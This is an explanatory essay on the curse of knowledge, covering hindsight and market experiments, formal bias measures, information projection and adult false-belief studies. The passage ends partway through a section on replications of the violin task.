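# The curse of knowledge in better-informed interpreters of other minds

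## What the curse of knowledge is

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much others share that knowledge, even when they know the others lack it. *Information Projection* (Madarász, 2012) gives an example of this general mistake from a book about Microsoft by Michael Cusumano and Richard Selby. When Microsoft began surveying users about whether features were easy to use, the usability group would report that six out of ten people could not manage a feature, and the developers would ask where the group had found six dumb people. The developers knew where the feature was and what it did, and they had trouble imagining how the screen looked to someone who did not.

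In this story, the developer is the *interpreter*, the one who works out what someone else believes, knows or wants. The user is the *less-informed person*. The developer's familiarity with the feature is *private information*, which the interpreter has and the less-informed person does not. The curse of knowledge occurs when private information shifts the interpreter's estimate of the other person's beliefs towards the interpreter's own. Many wrong guesses about other minds have different causes and are not examples of the curse. For instance, a developer might underrate users because he thinks they are lazy, not because he knows the feature well.

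Psychologists and economists have measured the bias in human interpreters since the 1970s. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether language models, programs that learn to write by training on large amounts of text, misjudge people and fictional characters who know less than the models do.

### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

The idea grew out of research on hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments with students in Israel, in a paper that a medical journal later reprinted as a classic, Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In Experiment 1 the students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other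 groups also read a final sentence saying what had really happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false one.

Fischhoff ran this design six times, with four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons between people who had been told an outcome and people who had not. In all 24, people who believed that an outcome had occurred judged it more probable. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and individual rises ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. In one version, readers of the bare passage gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while readers who thought that the British had won put the chance at 57.2%. Being told an outcome also changed how relevant people found parts of the passage. Readers who believed in a British victory rated the sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 on a seven-point scale of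 relevance, while readers who believed in a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

So far this is not an error about anyone's mind, and it may not be an error at all, since Fischhoff allowed that an outcome can teach something. A judge who already knew of four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won, could reasonably raise his estimate above 50% on learning of a third Gurkha victory. It becomes an error when people are asked to disregard the outcome and fail to do so. In Experiment 2, eighty students read the passages with an outcome attached, and Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still gave the reported outcome a probability 9.2 points higher than people who had not been told it.

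Experiment 3 comes closest to the curse of knowledge. In it, 94 students guessed the answers of students at other universities. Some of the 94 were told an outcome. The cover of their booklet said that the other students had not received it, and a reminder before each set of questions repeated this. Knowing the outcome still raised the guesses for 14 of the 16 reported outcomes, by 8.7 points on average. The increase in Experiment 1 was 10.8 points, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the instruction to think like someone who didn't know the outcome did very little. Fischhoff also found that guesses about others closely resembled what people in the same position had said about themselves. He concluded that his participants answered for the other students by asking what they would have thought themselves.

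Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated Experiment 2 in 2021 with 890 participants and found the bias, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find it. Madarász counts hundreds of studies that support hindsight bias, using a variety of methods, so two failures probably do not cast serious doubt on the bias, but they are a reason not to rely on Fischhoff's exact figures. The successful replication concerns how people reconstruct their own earlier view. Experiment 3's claim about other people needs support from studies of a different design.

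### The name and the formal definition

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) brought the finding into economics in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*. They took the name from Robin Hogarth, a researcher on judgement and decision-making, whom they credit in a footnote. Economists who model trade between people with unequal information usually assume that the better-informed side can work out exactly what the other side thinks. On this assumption, a seller knows both what the goods are worth and what the buyer thinks they are worth, and profits from the difference. If the seller's own knowledge affects his estimate of what the buyer thinks, he will misprice the goods and may lose money that a less informed seller would have kept, which makes the knowledge a curse. Camerer and colleagues tested this with students who traded assets for real money.

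Let X be the thing to forecast, such as a company's earnings per share. If X is an event, it equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Let I₀ be the less-informed person's information and I₁ the interpreter's. The definition assumes that I₁ contains everything in I₀ and something more. E(X|I₀) is the best forecast of X from I₀ alone. "E" is short for expected value, an average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, and the upright bar means "given". E(X|I₁) is the best forecast from the interpreter's fuller information.

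The interpreter's job is to forecast a forecast. In symbols that is E[E(X|I₀)|I₁], the best estimate, given I₁, of what someone with only I₀ will predict. A rule of probability theory, the law of iterated expectations, fixes the answer:

E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = E(X|I₀)

The reason is simple once one sees what the interpreter has in hand. Everything in I₀ is also in I₁, so the interpreter can repeat the other person's calculation and arrive at its exact result. The best estimate of a number one already has is that number. Whatever else I₁ contains bears on X itself and has no bearing on what follows from I₀. (Many writers, Madarász among them, use the law in its other direction, E[E(X|I₁)|I₀] = E(X|I₀). In that form it means that people cannot expect better information to move their forecast one way rather than the other.)

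E(X|I₀) is therefore the *no-bias answer*. An interpreter under the curse of knowledge gives an estimate somewhere between that answer and his own view of X:

biased estimate = wE(X|I₁) + (1 − w)E(X|I₀)

The number w is the *bias weight*. At w = 0 the interpreter obeys the law of iterated expectations, and at w = 1 he behaves as if everyone knew what he knows. Solving the formula for w lets us measure it from an interpreter's estimate. It equals the distance between his estimate and the no-bias answer, divided by the distance between his own view and the no-bias answer.

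Suppose people who have read a report on a company, but have not seen its results, forecast earnings of $3.00 a share. The true figure is $4.00. An analyst who has seen the true figure has to guess their forecast, and says $3.40. An unbiased guess would be $3.00. Hers is $0.40 higher, out of a $1.00 gap between the forecast and the true figure, so w = 0.4. The formula then gives her guess as 0.4 × 4.00 + 0.6 × 3.00 = 3.40.

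The measure w is undefined when the uninformed forecast is right, because the distance in the denominator is then zero. When the forecast is nearly right, a tiny error in the guess produces a very large w. Estimates can also fall below 0 or above 1, though Camerer and colleagues found this rare.

The value of w also depends heavily on what one takes to be the interpreter's own view, as Fischhoff's third experiment shows. Someone who has just read that the Gurkhas won should, strictly, put the probability of that outcome at 100%. The probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 100% and so average 25%, which is 75 points short of certainty. A shift of 8.7 points out of 75 gives a w of about 0.12. But one can also take the interpreter's own view to be the probability that people who knew the outcome thought the passage itself supported. That probability had shifted by 10.8 points in Experiment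 1, and 8.7 out of 10.8 gives a w of about 0.8. Both figures are rough arithmetic on Fischhoff's averages, and the larger one mixes different groups of participants. Still, values of w from two experiments are comparable only if both define the interpreter's own view in the same way.

### When the weight counts as a bias

A w above zero is not always a mistake. The analyst in the invented example may have good reason to think that some of the people whose forecast she is guessing have seen the results after all. Call the probability that any one of them has seen the results p. Such a person forecasts E(X|I₁), and a person who has not seen them forecasts E(X|I₀). The correct estimate of the average forecast is then

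pE(X|I₁) + (1 − p)E(X|I₀)

This is the formula for the biased estimate, with p in place of w. The curse of knowledge is only the excess of w over p. If p is 0.4, the analyst's estimate of 3.40 is exactly right. If p is 0.25, the right answer is 3.25, and her estimate is 0.15 too high. If p is 0.6, the right answer is 3.60, and she has underestimated how much the others know.

Madarász builds the comparison into his model of the bias, which he calls information projection. If the true probability that someone else has a piece of information is p, his interpreter believes it is (1 − ρ)p + ρ. The degree of projection, ρ, runs from 0 for a correct belief to 1 for the belief that everyone shares the information. Setting the interpreter's estimate equal to w gives ρ = (w − p)/(1 − p). For the analyst with w = 0.4 and p = 0.25, ρ is 0.2. When p is zero, ρ equals w.

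In a 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, which Madarász reviews, p was small but not zero. Newton had people choose a well-known song from a list and tap out its rhythm for a listener. The tappers had to allow for some chance that the rhythm would give the song away. They predicted that listeners would name about 50% of the songs, but listeners named only 2.5% of the 120, which puts ρ at roughly 0.49. In later studies, bystanders overestimated in the same way only if they knew the song, which suggests that the tappers' error was not merely vanity about their tapping.

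An experimenter needs to fix p at zero and tell participants so, because a participant who suspects that the others have learned the information will give a sensible answer that looks biased. Fischhoff's booklets met this requirement in Experiment 3. So did the instructions that Camerer and colleagues read to their traders, which explained that the other group had seen the same company reports without the actual earnings. Outside the laboratory, p is seldom zero and nobody states its value. Philosophers have long discussed, under the name of the principle of charity, how much knowledge an interpreter should attribute to others by default.

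The definition also requires that I₀ lie inside I₁, which is harder to guarantee. Camerer and colleagues concede that they could not be certain of this, because one group of students made the forecasts and another guessed them. If the forecasters had known something about the companies that the traders did not, the true earnings would have been a legitimate clue to their forecasts, since well-informed forecasts tend to be close to the truth. Some movement towards the true figure would then have been reasonable even at p = 0. They found no evidence that the two groups differed in this way. They also asked other students to guess the forecasts without knowing the earnings, and those guesses were not systematically too high or too low.

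Madarász's deeper objection to w is that it measures where a guess falls, which he argues is a poor guide to how much knowledge the interpreter attributes to the other person. In his example, three people think about the return on an asset. Alex knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so he expects 0.5. Gremin has learnt that it is either 0 or 0.75, with equal chances, so he expects 0.375. Tanya knows that it is 0.75. Gremin is better informed than Alex, yet his expectation is further from Tanya's. If Tanya wrongly believes that Alex knows what Gremin knows, her estimate of Alex's forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.375, away from her own view. She has overestimated his knowledge, but the formula gives w = −0.5, a value that indicates the opposite of a bias.

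Cases like this need an interpreter who projects only part of what she knows. With a single piece of private information, such as the earnings figure, w and ρ give the same average guess but can differ about the individual guesses behind it. An analyst who leans towards her own view may expect every uninformed person to guess about 3.40, whereas one who projects with ρ = 0.4 expects four in ten of them to guess 4.00 and the rest to guess 3.00. Experiments that record only an estimate of the average cannot distinguish these two patterns, and w is an adequate measure for most such experiments.

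### Biases that resemble it

Hindsight bias is the bias most closely related to the curse of knowledge. Camerer and colleagues describe it as the same failure over time, where the less-informed person is oneself, or someone else, before the outcome was known. In its purest form, it is a failure of memory. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, for events they believed had happened, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The curse of knowledge can occur without any lapse of time or use of memory. The developer can misjudge what the user knows while they sit in the same room, and may never have been in the user's position. Fischhoff's Experiment 3 is an example of both biases, because it concerns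 what other people thought before an outcome.

The false-consensus effect concerns choices and attitudes. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, reported four studies in which people took their own responses to be relatively common. They also thought that a response like their own revealed little about the person who gave it, and that a different response revealed more. The effect does not require one person to know more than another. Two people with the same facts about a proposal, one for it and one against, can each overestimate how many would agree with them. The effect is harder to separate from the curse of knowledge when an opinion rests on private information. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, include beliefs, along with preferences and behaviours, among the things whose popularity people overestimate, and Camerer and colleagues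 cite the 1977 study as evidence that better-informed people cannot easily simulate others. A workable test is whether the disagreement would vanish if the other person received the missing information. If it would, the interpreter's mistake was about knowledge.

In the illusion of transparency, the private information is about the interpreter's own inner state. Thomas Gilovich, Victoria Medvec and Kenneth Savitsky found that people overestimate the chance that others will notice their emotions or catch them in a lie. The face and voice do reveal something, so p is above zero, but the interpreter overestimates how much they reveal. Madarász treats this illusion, hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge as forms of one error, the projection of private information. This grouping is useful for building economic models. Separating the three still matters for measurement, because an experimenter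 can set p to zero when the private information is a company's earnings, but not when a person's face might reveal a lie.

Cursed equilibrium is a different mistake from the curse of knowledge, and the less-informed party usually makes it. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result also depends on others' choices. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) started from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overpay because he overlooks what the lower bids reveal about the object. In the paper's model, each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know.

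Eyster and Rabin illustrate cursedness with a used car at a fixed price of 1,000 dollars. The seller knows whether the car is a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a peach, worth 2,000 dollars to him and 3,000 to the buyer. The buyer thinks the two are equally likely. A sensible seller sells at that price only if the car is a lemon, so a sensible buyer refuses. A cursed buyer assigns probability χ to the possibility that the seller sells half the time whatever the car's quality, and 1 − χ to the truth, that the seller sells only lemons. He therefore believes that a car on offer is a peach with probability χ/2 and is worth 1,500χ dollars to him on average. If χ is more than two thirds, that value exceeds the price, so he buys and always gets a lemon.

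The buyer in this story knows less than the seller. A seller under the curse of knowledge would err in the opposite direction, by treating the buyer as if the buyer could see the defects too. If he were free to set the price, he would ask less for a lemon than an unsuspecting buyer would pay. Camerer and colleagues point out that this can even improve the market, because prices come to reflect faults that buyers cannot observe.

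Madarász (2015), in *Projection Equilibrium*, adds a testable difference between cursed players and players who project their information. Cursed players correctly predict their opponents' average behaviour, whereas players who project get even the average wrong, because they expect opponents to react to facts those opponents do not have. In an auction where each bidder knows what the object is worth to him and the winner pays his own bid, cursed equilibrium gives the same predictions as standard theory, because no bidder has anything to learn from the others. Information projection can lead to higher bids in this auction. A bidder who partly believes that her rivals have seen her valuation expects those who value the object less than she does to bid more aggressively, so she raises her own bid to stay ahead.

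## Experiments with markets and money

Fischhoff's students lost nothing by guessing badly, and economists had reasons to doubt that the bias would persist when money was at stake. Camerer and colleagues considered three such reasons and tested them in their 1989 experiments. People may think carelessly when they aren't paid for accuracy. Outside the laboratory, they often learn how their predictions turned out and can correct themselves. And in a market, a few unbiased traders may set the price even when most others are biased.

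### The design of the 1989 experiments

In the first stage, 51 students at the Wharton business school forecast the 1980 earnings per share of eight real companies. For each company, they read a report from Value Line, an investor service, with ten years of annual earnings, three years of quarterly earnings and a writer's January 1980 view of the company's prospects. Students earned a dollar for each forecast within 10% of the true figure. The companies were named, but none was well known.

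Two months later, two groups of nine other Wharton students traded assets linked to these forecasts. They read the same reports, but with the actual 1980 earnings printed in a box that had been blank for the forecasters. For each company, every trader started with two assets and $50, and bought and sold by calling out prices over two short trading periods. Traders could also sell assets they did not own, as long as they later paid the dividend on them, so anyone who thought the price was too high could profit from that opinion. At the end, each asset paid a dividend equal to the average of the earlier forecasts and became worthless.

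The actual earnings therefore had no effect on what an asset paid. The invented company from earlier had an average forecast of $3.00 and true earnings of $4.00, so its asset pays $3.00. A trader whose estimate has risen to $3.40 will buy at $3.30 and lose 30 cents on each asset. The seller who ignored the true figure gains the same 30 cents. Traders also guessed the first group's average before, between and after the two trading periods, and earned 25 cents for each guess within 10% of it.

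The report on Diamond Shamrock, a producer of oil, gas and chemicals, suggests why the true figure was hard to ignore, though Camerer and colleagues offer it only as an example of how the curse might operate. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Value Line's writer had noted that buying a coal company reduced the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the effect should be smaller in 1980. Someone who knows the outcome can add 30 cents to $3.37, get $3.67, and suppose that any careful reader would have done the same. But the first group read that sentence among others that gave reasons for pessimism. Earnings had dropped from $4.28 in 1977, and the writer expected chemical sales to fall soon, worried about the refinery's supply of crude oil, and thought the recession a reason for caution. The 30 cents stand out to a reader who knows that earnings rose, because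 they explain the rise. Fischhoff's readers had likewise found a sentence more relevant when it fitted the ending they had been given.

### What happened to prices and guesses

Each asset's price settled between the first group's average forecast, which unbiased traders would have paid, and the company's actual earnings, which fully biased traders would have paid. Statistical tests rejected both the hypothesis of no bias and that of full bias. A general reluctance to pay for risky assets cannot explain the shift towards actual earnings, because it would have lowered every price, whereas the shift raised some prices and lowered others.

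Trading reduced the bias somewhat. In 11 of the 13 comparisons that allowed a measurement, prices were less biased in the second period than in the first, but only four of those differences were significant. Prices were more biased in the other two comparisons, and both of those differences were significant. The traders' guesses changed less. Just over half either did not change or did not clearly move towards one extreme and away from the other. Of the 131 guesses that clearly moved, 83 became less biased and 48 became more biased.

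To test whether the market itself was responsible, Camerer and colleagues gave the guessing task to 32 business students at the University of Chicago, who did no trading. They too knew the actual earnings, and earned a dollar for each guess within 10% of the first group's average. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after each company and 19 did not. This feedback made no overall difference, but an experiment with such small groups could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the comparisons for individual companies pointed in both directions. Camerer and colleagues also conclude that incentives did not reduce the bias, but the design cannot show this because every participant was paid for accuracy. It shows only that the bias persists when people earn a dollar for each accurate guess.

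The unbiased guesses mentioned earlier came from another 31 Chicago students, who had not seen the 1980 earnings. Students could therefore predict other students' forecasts well enough from the report alone, and adding only the 1980 earnings made the predictions worse.

The traders' final guesses showed, on average, about half as much bias as the guesses of the Chicago students who knew the earnings. Madarász puts the bias at 60% for individual judgements and 30% for market prices, or a w of 0.6 and 0.3. The difference was significant for three of the eight companies, and for two of the eight, Diamond Shamrock included, the traders were slightly more biased. Apart from trading, the traders also differed from the students in that they came from another university, had taken part in market experiments before, and were on their third guess about each company when Camerer and colleagues made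 the comparison.

### Why trading helped

Traders were unlikely to go bankrupt in these experiments, so Camerer and colleagues looked beyond the familiar argument that markets correct mistakes by bankrupting the people who make them. They suspected that the less biased traders traded more, and that the others learned from watching them. Everyone could see all bids, offers and trades in the current period on an overhead projector.

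They ranked the nine traders in each market by their first guess, from −4 for the most biased to +4 for the least, and noted who made each bid, offer or acceptance. If bias were unrelated to activity, the average rank of the person acting would be zero. It was 0.30, so the less biased traders acted more often, and the effect was reliable but small. The average was highest, at 0.43, for the first five actions in a period and fell almost to zero by the sixteenth.

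The explanation also holds only if less biased traders know that they are less biased, because traders who wrongly believe they are the best judges will trade just as eagerly. After the experiment, the traders could earn $2 by correctly predicting their own rank. Their predicted and actual ranks in earnings from guessing had correlations of 0.58 in one market and 0.78 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. The traders had by then seen eight dividends announced, so these figures probably overstate how well they knew their rank while trading.

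The traders who earned the most from accurate guesses did not reliably earn the most from trading. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 in one market and −0.03 in the other. Better estimates therefore seem to have brought little profit, which makes it hard to be confident in the explanation that the better estimators were leading the market.

The conclusions about markets are based on 18 people. Members of a group watched one another's bids, so their judgements were not independent, and for some purposes the experiment contains only two observations. Each company had only two trading periods, and Camerer and colleagues thought that more periods might have reduced the bias further. They also responded to the objection that professionals have more money at stake and more practice. They said that large incentives and long training had done little to improve learning in other laboratory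 studies, and that their students received quicker and cleaner feedback than professionals usually do.

There is little direct evidence about professionals. Madarász cites a 2009 paper in which Bruno Biais and Martin Weber studied hindsight bias in investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, and found support for a model in which the bias makes people react too little to financial news. That work concerns people's memory of their own earlier beliefs. Auction research on experienced managers deals with a different mistake, Eyster and Rabin's cursedness. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) cites a 1989 experiment in which managers of construction firms suffered from the winner's curse as badly as students did, but also notes that cursedness typically declines as people gain experience in the laboratory. These findings don't show whether experience also helps people disregard what they themselves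 know.

### Paying for harmful information

The closest thing to a replication is a pair of sessions, with 18 people in all, that Camerer described in a 1992 review. He auctioned the actual earnings figures before the guessing began. According to Madarász, the sessions confirmed the 1989 findings. They also raised a new question, whether people know that the information will hurt them. At first most participants offered to pay for it, but after the fourth round very few did, and some asked to be paid to accept it.

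Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) pursued the question in three larger experiments, reported in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*. In the first, 14 students had ten minutes to solve a puzzle that depended on a single insight. Another 99 students each saw the puzzle and predicted how long one of the solvers would need. About half of these predictors also received the solution. A predictor earned one cent for every second predicted, but nothing if the solver finished sooner. This rule put predictors in the position of a firm that wants to refine an invention for as long as possible before a rival launches the same thing.

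The solvers took 422 seconds on average, counting the eight who never finished as taking the full ten minutes. Predictors without the solution expected 281 seconds, and those with it expected 216. Even the uninformed predictors guessed 141 seconds too low, and knowing the solution added another 65 seconds to the error. The informed predictors earned $1.46 on average and the others $1.77, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

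Another 53 students chose whether to be paid the earnings of a randomly picked informed predictor or a randomly picked uninformed one. On average, they expected informed predictors to earn $3.43 and uninformed ones $2.77, and 33 of the 53 chose an informed predictor. That majority is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in expected earnings is less likely to be.

The second experiment used short video clips that alternated between two nearly identical photographs. In one clip, the shadow of a helicopter appeared in only one of the photographs. Such differences are very hard to find but seem obvious once pointed out. Sixty-six students watched three clips and guessed what percentage of classmates who had not been told the difference would spot it. They earned $10 for a guess within two percentage points and $5 for one within five. They received no help on one clip, the instructions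 revealed the difference on another, and on the third they could open an envelope to learn it if they gave up a 50-cent bonus.

Only 20% of the students without help spotted the difference. On average, these students guessed that 30% would, while students whose instructions revealed the difference guessed 58%. The 13 students who spotted it unaided also overestimated, guessing 63% even though they had experienced the search first-hand, while those who missed it guessed 22%. Loewenstein and colleagues note that this could also be the false-consensus effect, with each student expecting others to perform as he had.

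Nineteen of the 66 students, or 29%, paid to open the envelope. They guessed 55% on average and none won a prize for accuracy, whereas those who kept it shut guessed 35% and earned an average of $1.49. But the results depended on the order of the clips. Only one of the 21 students who faced the choice on their first clip opened the envelope, compared with 40% of the rest. Among students who faced it on their last clip, after guessing both with and without the information, those who opened the envelope guessed slightly better than those who did not, perhaps because some had learned to allow for the information's effect.

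To study learning more directly, the third experiment had 59 new students choose six times whether to receive the winnings of an informed or an uninformed guesser from the second experiment. Choosing an informed guesser cost 10 cents. After each choice, students saw the guess and its earnings, and from the third round they also saw the true percentage. Informed guessers earned them an average of 30 cents after the fee, compared with $1.17 for uninformed guessers. The share of students choosing an informed guesser was 22% in the first round, 37% in the second and 19% in the sixth. The decline after the third round was statistically significant, but students who had often chosen informed guessers tended to keep choosing them. A reviewer suggested that some students may have taken the price as a sign that the information was worth having.

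The studies gave people different things to learn, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the 1989 finding that feedback was useless. The Chicago students had to stop a number they already knew from affecting their estimates. The students in the third experiment only had to notice which kind of guesser earned more, and Camerer's bidders only had to stop buying. People may well learn to avoid harmful information, or to rely on someone who lacks it, without getting any better at ignoring it. Neither strategy helps an interpreter who already has the information and cannot hand the job to anyone else.

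The results also depend on the kind of problem. Loewenstein and colleagues cite 1989 work by Stephen Hoch and George Loewenstein in which learning the answer to a trivia question often improved people's predictions of whether others would know it. A surprising answer is a sign that few people will get it right. Learning the solution to an insight puzzle makes predictions worse, because the solution looks obvious and hides how hard it was to find. The video clips therefore don't show that knowing an answer always makes someone a worse judge of its difficulty.

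### Information projection and the judging of other people's work

Because Madarász's model of information projection describes a mistaken belief about who has which facts, it can also predict what people will conclude from others' behavior. The video experiment allows a rough estimate of ρ, the degree of projection. The true success rate was 20% and the informed guess was 58%, so ρ is 0.38 divided by 0.80, or about 0.48, almost the same as for Newton's tappers. But students without the information already guessed 30%, so projection does not account for the whole error. Measured from 30%, ρ is about 0.40.

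Madarász illustrates the consequences with a dinner party. Alex will cook either fish or meat for his guest, Tanya. She thinks he is equally likely to be kind or selfish. If kind, he will try to serve the dish she likes; if selfish, he will serve the one he likes, which is equally likely to be fish or meat. Alex has only a hint about her taste, and the hint is right two times out of three. A kind Alex therefore serves the right dish with probability 2/3, and a selfish one with probability 1/2. If Tanya allows for his limited information, the right dish raises her estimate that Alex is kind from 1/2 to 4/7, and the wrong dish lowers it to 2/5.

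If Tanya projects fully, she believes that Alex knows her taste and expects a kind host always to serve the right dish. The right dish then raises her estimate to 2/3, and the wrong dish lowers it to zero, since she thinks only a selfish host could have served it. She reads too much into the meal in both cases, but the errors do not cancel out. Alex serves the right dish with probability 7/12, so her estimate averages 7/12 × 2/3, or about 39%, when the correct average is 50%. Hosts who lack her information will on average seem less kind to her than they are.

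The same reasoning applies to competence. A small tumour may be hard to find on an early X-ray but easy to see once later images show where to look. A reviewer who has the later images, and judges as if the radiologist had them too, will expect a good radiologist to have found the tumour at the time, and so will underrate radiologists on average. Madarász argues that experts who foresee this will protect themselves. A radiologist may order an unnecessary scan because a reviewer will probably have a similar one later, or avoid a test whose ambiguous result will look like a clear warning in hindsight. Closer scrutiny would encourage both behaviours.

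This argument assumes that the people under review expect the reviewer to be biased. Madarasz, Danz and Wang (2014), in *Biases of Others*, tested that assumption with principals, who assess someone's work, and agents, who do it. The better-informed principals exaggerated how far the agents should act as if they had the same information. The agents anticipated this, as shown by the incentive schemes they chose and their estimates of what the principals believed.

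The model uses a single number, ρ, for both tendencies. In the later version of the paper, *The Biases of Others* (2018), ρ measures how far people project onto others, and ρ² enters into how far they anticipate others' projection onto them. People foresee the bias in others but underestimate it, and according to the model they underestimate it because they project too. Madarász and colleagues report that the two tendencies were distributed across participants much as this link predicts. This result tests the theory more strictly than another demonstration of the bias would, because the formula for w does not predict what the less-informed person expects.

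Two other experiments studied decisions based on misjudging people in this way. In *Never underestimate your opponent*, Danz (2020) let people see some of their competitors' past performance and then choose between competing in a tournament and being paid for each piece of work. He varied whether they had hindsight information about the competitors' tasks. Such information makes a task look easier, so an ordinary performance looks poor. Danz found that hindsight bias led people to rank themselves too high and to enter the competition too often. In *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015) asked people to predict results at the 2010 football World Cup and later to recall their predictions. The participants also played a game in which they could delegate a decision. The working paper, *I'll do it by myself as I knew it all along*,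 reported that those who misremembered their predictions in the direction of the results more often made poor choices about delegating. This second finding is a correlation, and some other trait could cause both errors.

People project their tastes onto others as well as their knowledge. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) had people predict how much more of a tedious task others would agree to do. The predictors projected their own current tastes onto the workers even when the two plainly differed, for instance because one was more tired. More facts about the task would not remove that difference, so this error is related to the curse of knowledge but distinct from it. This leaves open whether the bias in the market experiments comes from something specific to knowledge or from a more general habit of using oneself as a model of others.

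### How a seller's bias can help a market

The traders who overlooked the first group's ignorance lost money, but Camerer and colleagues argue that the same failing can make people better off overall. Economists have long known that hidden defects can destroy a market. In the used-car example, buyers who cannot tell lemons from peaches will pay at most $1,500, the average value to them. No owner of a peach will sell at that price, because the car is worth $2,000 to him. Buyers realise that only lemons are for sale and offer nothing, so the $1,000 gain from selling a peach to someone who values it at $3,000 is lost.

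Suppose instead that owners set the price and that each has a bias weight of 0.5. The owner of a peach partly assumes that buyers can see its quality, so he estimates their valuation as the midpoint between $3,000 and $1,500, and asks $2,250. The owner of a lemon takes the midpoint between zero and $1,500, and asks $750. Buyers can now infer quality from the price. Once they notice this, they can pay $2,250 for a peach and gain $750, while its owner gains $250. Together they gain the full $1,000 that the market had lost.

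The figures are only an illustration, and they depend on conditions that could easily fail. The bias weight has to exceed one third, or the owner of a peach will still expect less than his car is worth to him. Owners of lemons must also remain biased, because one who realises that buyers go by the price alone can ask $2,250 too, and the price then no longer distinguishes peaches from lemons. If competition and experience weaken the bias, as they partly did in the experiments, they will also weaken its benefit.

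There is some evidence that informed people give away more than they should. Camerer and colleagues cite a bargaining experiment by Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher in which only one side knew how much money there was to divide. To take full advantage of this, informed bargainers should have made the same offer whatever the amount, but they offered more when there was more to share. An inability to ignore the amount would explain this, but so would a wish to be fair. In Madarász's model, projection alone leads sellers to behave truthfully, without any concern for the buyer. Madarász finds this consistent with an experiment on trade with hidden quality that William Samuelson and Max Bazerman published in 1985.

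When the buyer is the biased party, the result can be much worse. In Madarász (2021), *Bargaining under the Illusion of Transparency*, the buyer privately knows how much she is willing to pay and overestimates the chance that the seller will learn this. If she names a price first, the seller does better than he could by posting a price himself. The paper also shows that, under certain conditions, the seller can capture the entire gain from the trade when he makes the offers and the two can haggle without delay.

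## Adults predicting someone with a false belief

Psychologists who study children have long used a simpler problem than the one the traders faced. They ask where someone will look for an object that another person moved while she was away. She should look where she left it, so the right answer is clear from the start. This is a *false-belief task*, a test that asks what someone with a mistaken belief thinks or will do.

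### From the children's task to the violin

The best-known false belief task goes back to a 1983 study by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues describe it in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* A child watches Sally hide an object and leave. Anne then moves the object, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look when she comes back. Across hundreds of repetitions, three-year-olds have consistently named the new location. By about four and a half or five, children tend to name the place where Sally left the object.

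Here the child is the interpreter. Sally was away when Anne moved the object, so the chance p that she knows the new location is zero. Any shift in the child's prediction towards that location is therefore a bias.

Samuel, Legg and colleagues (2018) point out in *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self–other and memory–belief distinctions* that adults find this task too easy for it to be informative. An adult who thinks Sally is 95% likely to look in the old place gives the same answer as one who thinks she is 60% likely to, so detecting a small bias requires a task in which answers can be slightly wrong.

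Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, therefore asked for percentages. Their participants, 155 Yale students, saw a picture of a girl called Vicki in a room with a sofa and four coloured containers. Vicki puts her violin in the blue container and goes outside to play. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin and rearranges the containers. A second picture showed the room afterwards, with the red container where the blue one had been. Participants then wrote the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

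The story had three versions, which differed by only a few words. In the ignorance condition, Denise moved the violin "to another container" and participants did not learn which. In the knowledge-plausible condition, she moved it to the red container, which stood where Vicki had left the violin, so Vicki might well look there. In the knowledge-implausible condition, Denise moved it to the purple container, which stood somewhere else, so Vicki had no reason to look there.

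Participants who knew that the violin was in the red container gave Vicki a 34% chance of looking there first, compared with 23% in the ignorance condition. They gave the blue container, which was the right answer, 59%, compared with 71% in the ignorance condition. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container had no reliable effect. These participants gave the purple container 6%, compared with 2% in the ignorance condition, and gave the blue one 73%. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing where an object is can distort adults' reasoning about someone else's belief, but only if they can see a plausible reason for the other person to look there.

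The bias was much smaller than in the market experiments. A participant who treated Vicki as knowing everything would have given the red container 100%. The estimate rose 11 points out of a possible 77, so the bias weight w is about 0.14, compared with about 0.6 for individual guesses in the markets.

### Seven larger experiments

Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, hoped to use the violin task to measure how well individual adults reason about other minds, and first tried to reproduce the original result. They measured effects with d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual answers). In the original study, knowing that the violin was in the red container had an effect of d = 0.47, surprisingly close to the values of 0.59 and 0.55 from comparable research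 on three- and four-year-olds.

They also added a comparison that Birch and Bloom had not reported. If plausibility matters, people who know the violin is in the red container should give that container a higher rating than people who know it is in the purple one do. The original averages were 34% and 19%, a plausibility effect of d = 0.65.

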